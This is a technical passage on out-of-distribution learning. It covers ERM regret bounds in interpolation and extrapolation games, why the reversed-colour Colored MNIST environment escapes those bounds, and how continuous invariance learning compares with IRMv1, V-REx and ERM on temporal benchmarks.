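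In the version called interpolation, the weights cannot be negative, so the adversary can present only mixtures of the original environments. A simple strategy is ERM, which here means choosing the parameters with the lowest total loss over all earlier rounds. Its regret grows no faster than $\log T$, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that no strategy can guarantee slower growth, even if the learner knows all the original environments in advance.

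In the version called extrapolation, weights can go down to $-\alpha$. An adversary that reacts to the learner's choices can then make regret grow in proportion to $T$. If the adversary must fix the whole sequence beforehand, the best possible rate is $\sqrt{T}$. ERM with random noise added to its objective achieves that rate, but only if it can solve hard minimisation problems. Guaranteeing that average regret shrinks at all is NP-hard under extrapolation, so probably no fast algorithm can do it.

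ERM therefore has the optimal rate of regret against the worst sequence, but other methods may do better on some sequences. The analysis also assumes that each original environment's loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere and has a single minimum. Neural network losses do not have this shape.

The result also supports cumulative rather than sequential training, because the learner has to minimise the loss over all earlier rounds. In linear regression with squared error, a few running sums can replace the old data, but a neural network would generally need the examples themselves.

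### Why reversed colours are a different test

In Colored MNIST, mixing a share $\lambda$ of the 80% environment with a share $1-\lambda$ of the 90% environment gives a colour reliability of

$$0.9 - 0.1\lambda.$$

If neither weight is negative, colour is right between 80% and 90% of the time. Colour is then a better cue than shape in every round, so ERM can be optimal while relying on colour. The reversed environment, where colour is right 10% of the time, requires a weight of 8 on the 80% environment and −7 on the 90% environment. That environment is far outside the mixtures with non-negative weights, so ERM's failure in the colour experiments does not contradict the theorem.

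The game also scores learners differently. Suppose the adversary may use such extreme weights and presents the reversed environment in the third round, after one round in each of the other two environments. ERM scores 10% in that round. Colour then predicts the label correctly in only 60% of ERM's pooled data, less often than shape does, so from the fourth round ERM relies on shape and scores 75%.

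One bad round has little effect on average regret over a long game, but the colour experiments measure accuracy in that round alone. A learner trained only on the newest environment would not recover in the same way, because after the third round it would rely on the reversed colours and fail again if the original ones returned.

### Time as a continuous index

Dividing time more finely gives IRM more environments to compare but leaves fewer examples in each. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) show in *Continuous Invariance Learning* that this can make invariance penalties fail. As they split the 50,000 training images of Colored MNIST into more environments, up to 1,024 with about 49 images each, accuracy with colour reversed fell to 50.4% for IRMv1 and 51.7% for V-REx.

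V-REx has trouble because the sampling error is almost as large as the differences in loss it should penalise. The shape rule's loss has a standard deviation of 0.48 from one image to the next, so its average over 49 images varies by about 0.07 by chance. The jointly fitted colour rule's true losses in the 80% and 90% environments are each only 0.09 from their mean. V-REx therefore penalises shape almost as if it were spurious. A network that always outputs a probability of one half has the same loss on every image and so incurs no penalty, which is consistent with the accuracies near 50%.

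Lin, Zhou and colleagues prove that, under simplified assumptions, V-REx can prefer a spurious feature with probability at least 1/4 when there are too many environments for the number of examples. Merging neighbouring periods reduces the noise, but it requires knowing where the boundaries should go.

Their own method avoids estimating a separate loss for each period. If the features $\Phi(x)$ are invariant, then once they are known, the label gives no further information about the time $t$. The method trains one network, $h$, to predict the time from the features, and another, $g$, to predict it from the features and the label. The penalty is the difference between their errors:

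$$\lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[(h(\Phi(x))-t)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(g(\Phi(x),y)-t)^2\big]\Big).$$

Suppose $t$ is 0 for the 90% environment and 1 for the 80% one. Colour alone does not reveal the time, so the best $h$ always predicts 0.5. If $g$ also receives the label, it can use whether the colour matches the label. Mismatches are twice as common in the 80% environment, so the best prediction is 0.67 for mismatched images and 0.47 for the rest. Adding the label therefore lowers the squared error by 0.0049 for colour, but makes no difference for shape. Shape becomes the better single cue when $\lambda$ exceeds about 28. Both networks learn from the whole data set, so the method still works if every image has its own time.

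However, the penalty checks only the average time. Suppose colour were 90% reliable at the start and end of the record and 80% reliable in the middle, in a symmetrical pattern. The label would then not change the average time, and the penalty would not detect colour. Training $h$ and $g$ to predict $t^2$ as well would catch this case.

With 1,024 time points on Colored MNIST, the method reached 67.2% test accuracy. On a version where the reliability of colour changed steadily over 1,000 time points, it reached 57.2%, compared with 13.5% for ERM and 49.7% for IRMv1's best result. Its training accuracy was about the same, at 57.4%, so it had largely stopped using colour. But a network could reach the same accuracy by following shape on less than a third of the images and guessing on the rest.

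Invariance methods beat ERM most clearly on some of the real datasets. One task was to predict whether processor use on Alipay's servers would exceed a threshold, with data from 10:00 to 15:00 kept for testing. ERM scored 57.4%, IRMv1 with hourly environments 66.5%, and the new method 71.3%. In a house-price task, the models were trained on homes built up to 1950 and tested on newer ones. ERM scored 73.9% and the new method 79.3%.

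The advantage was smaller on Yearbook. The method's accuracy in the worst later year was 71.2%, about eight points above ERM in the Wild-Time results, but only 1.6 points above plain fine-tuning. The method averaged 82.9% over the later years, below the 84.3% achieved by averaging the weights from different points in ordinary training.

All these results come from joint training. The method uses the time of each example but draws examples from the whole record throughout training. To compute the same penalty, a sequential learner would have to store earlier examples with their times, though it would not need the boundaries between environments.
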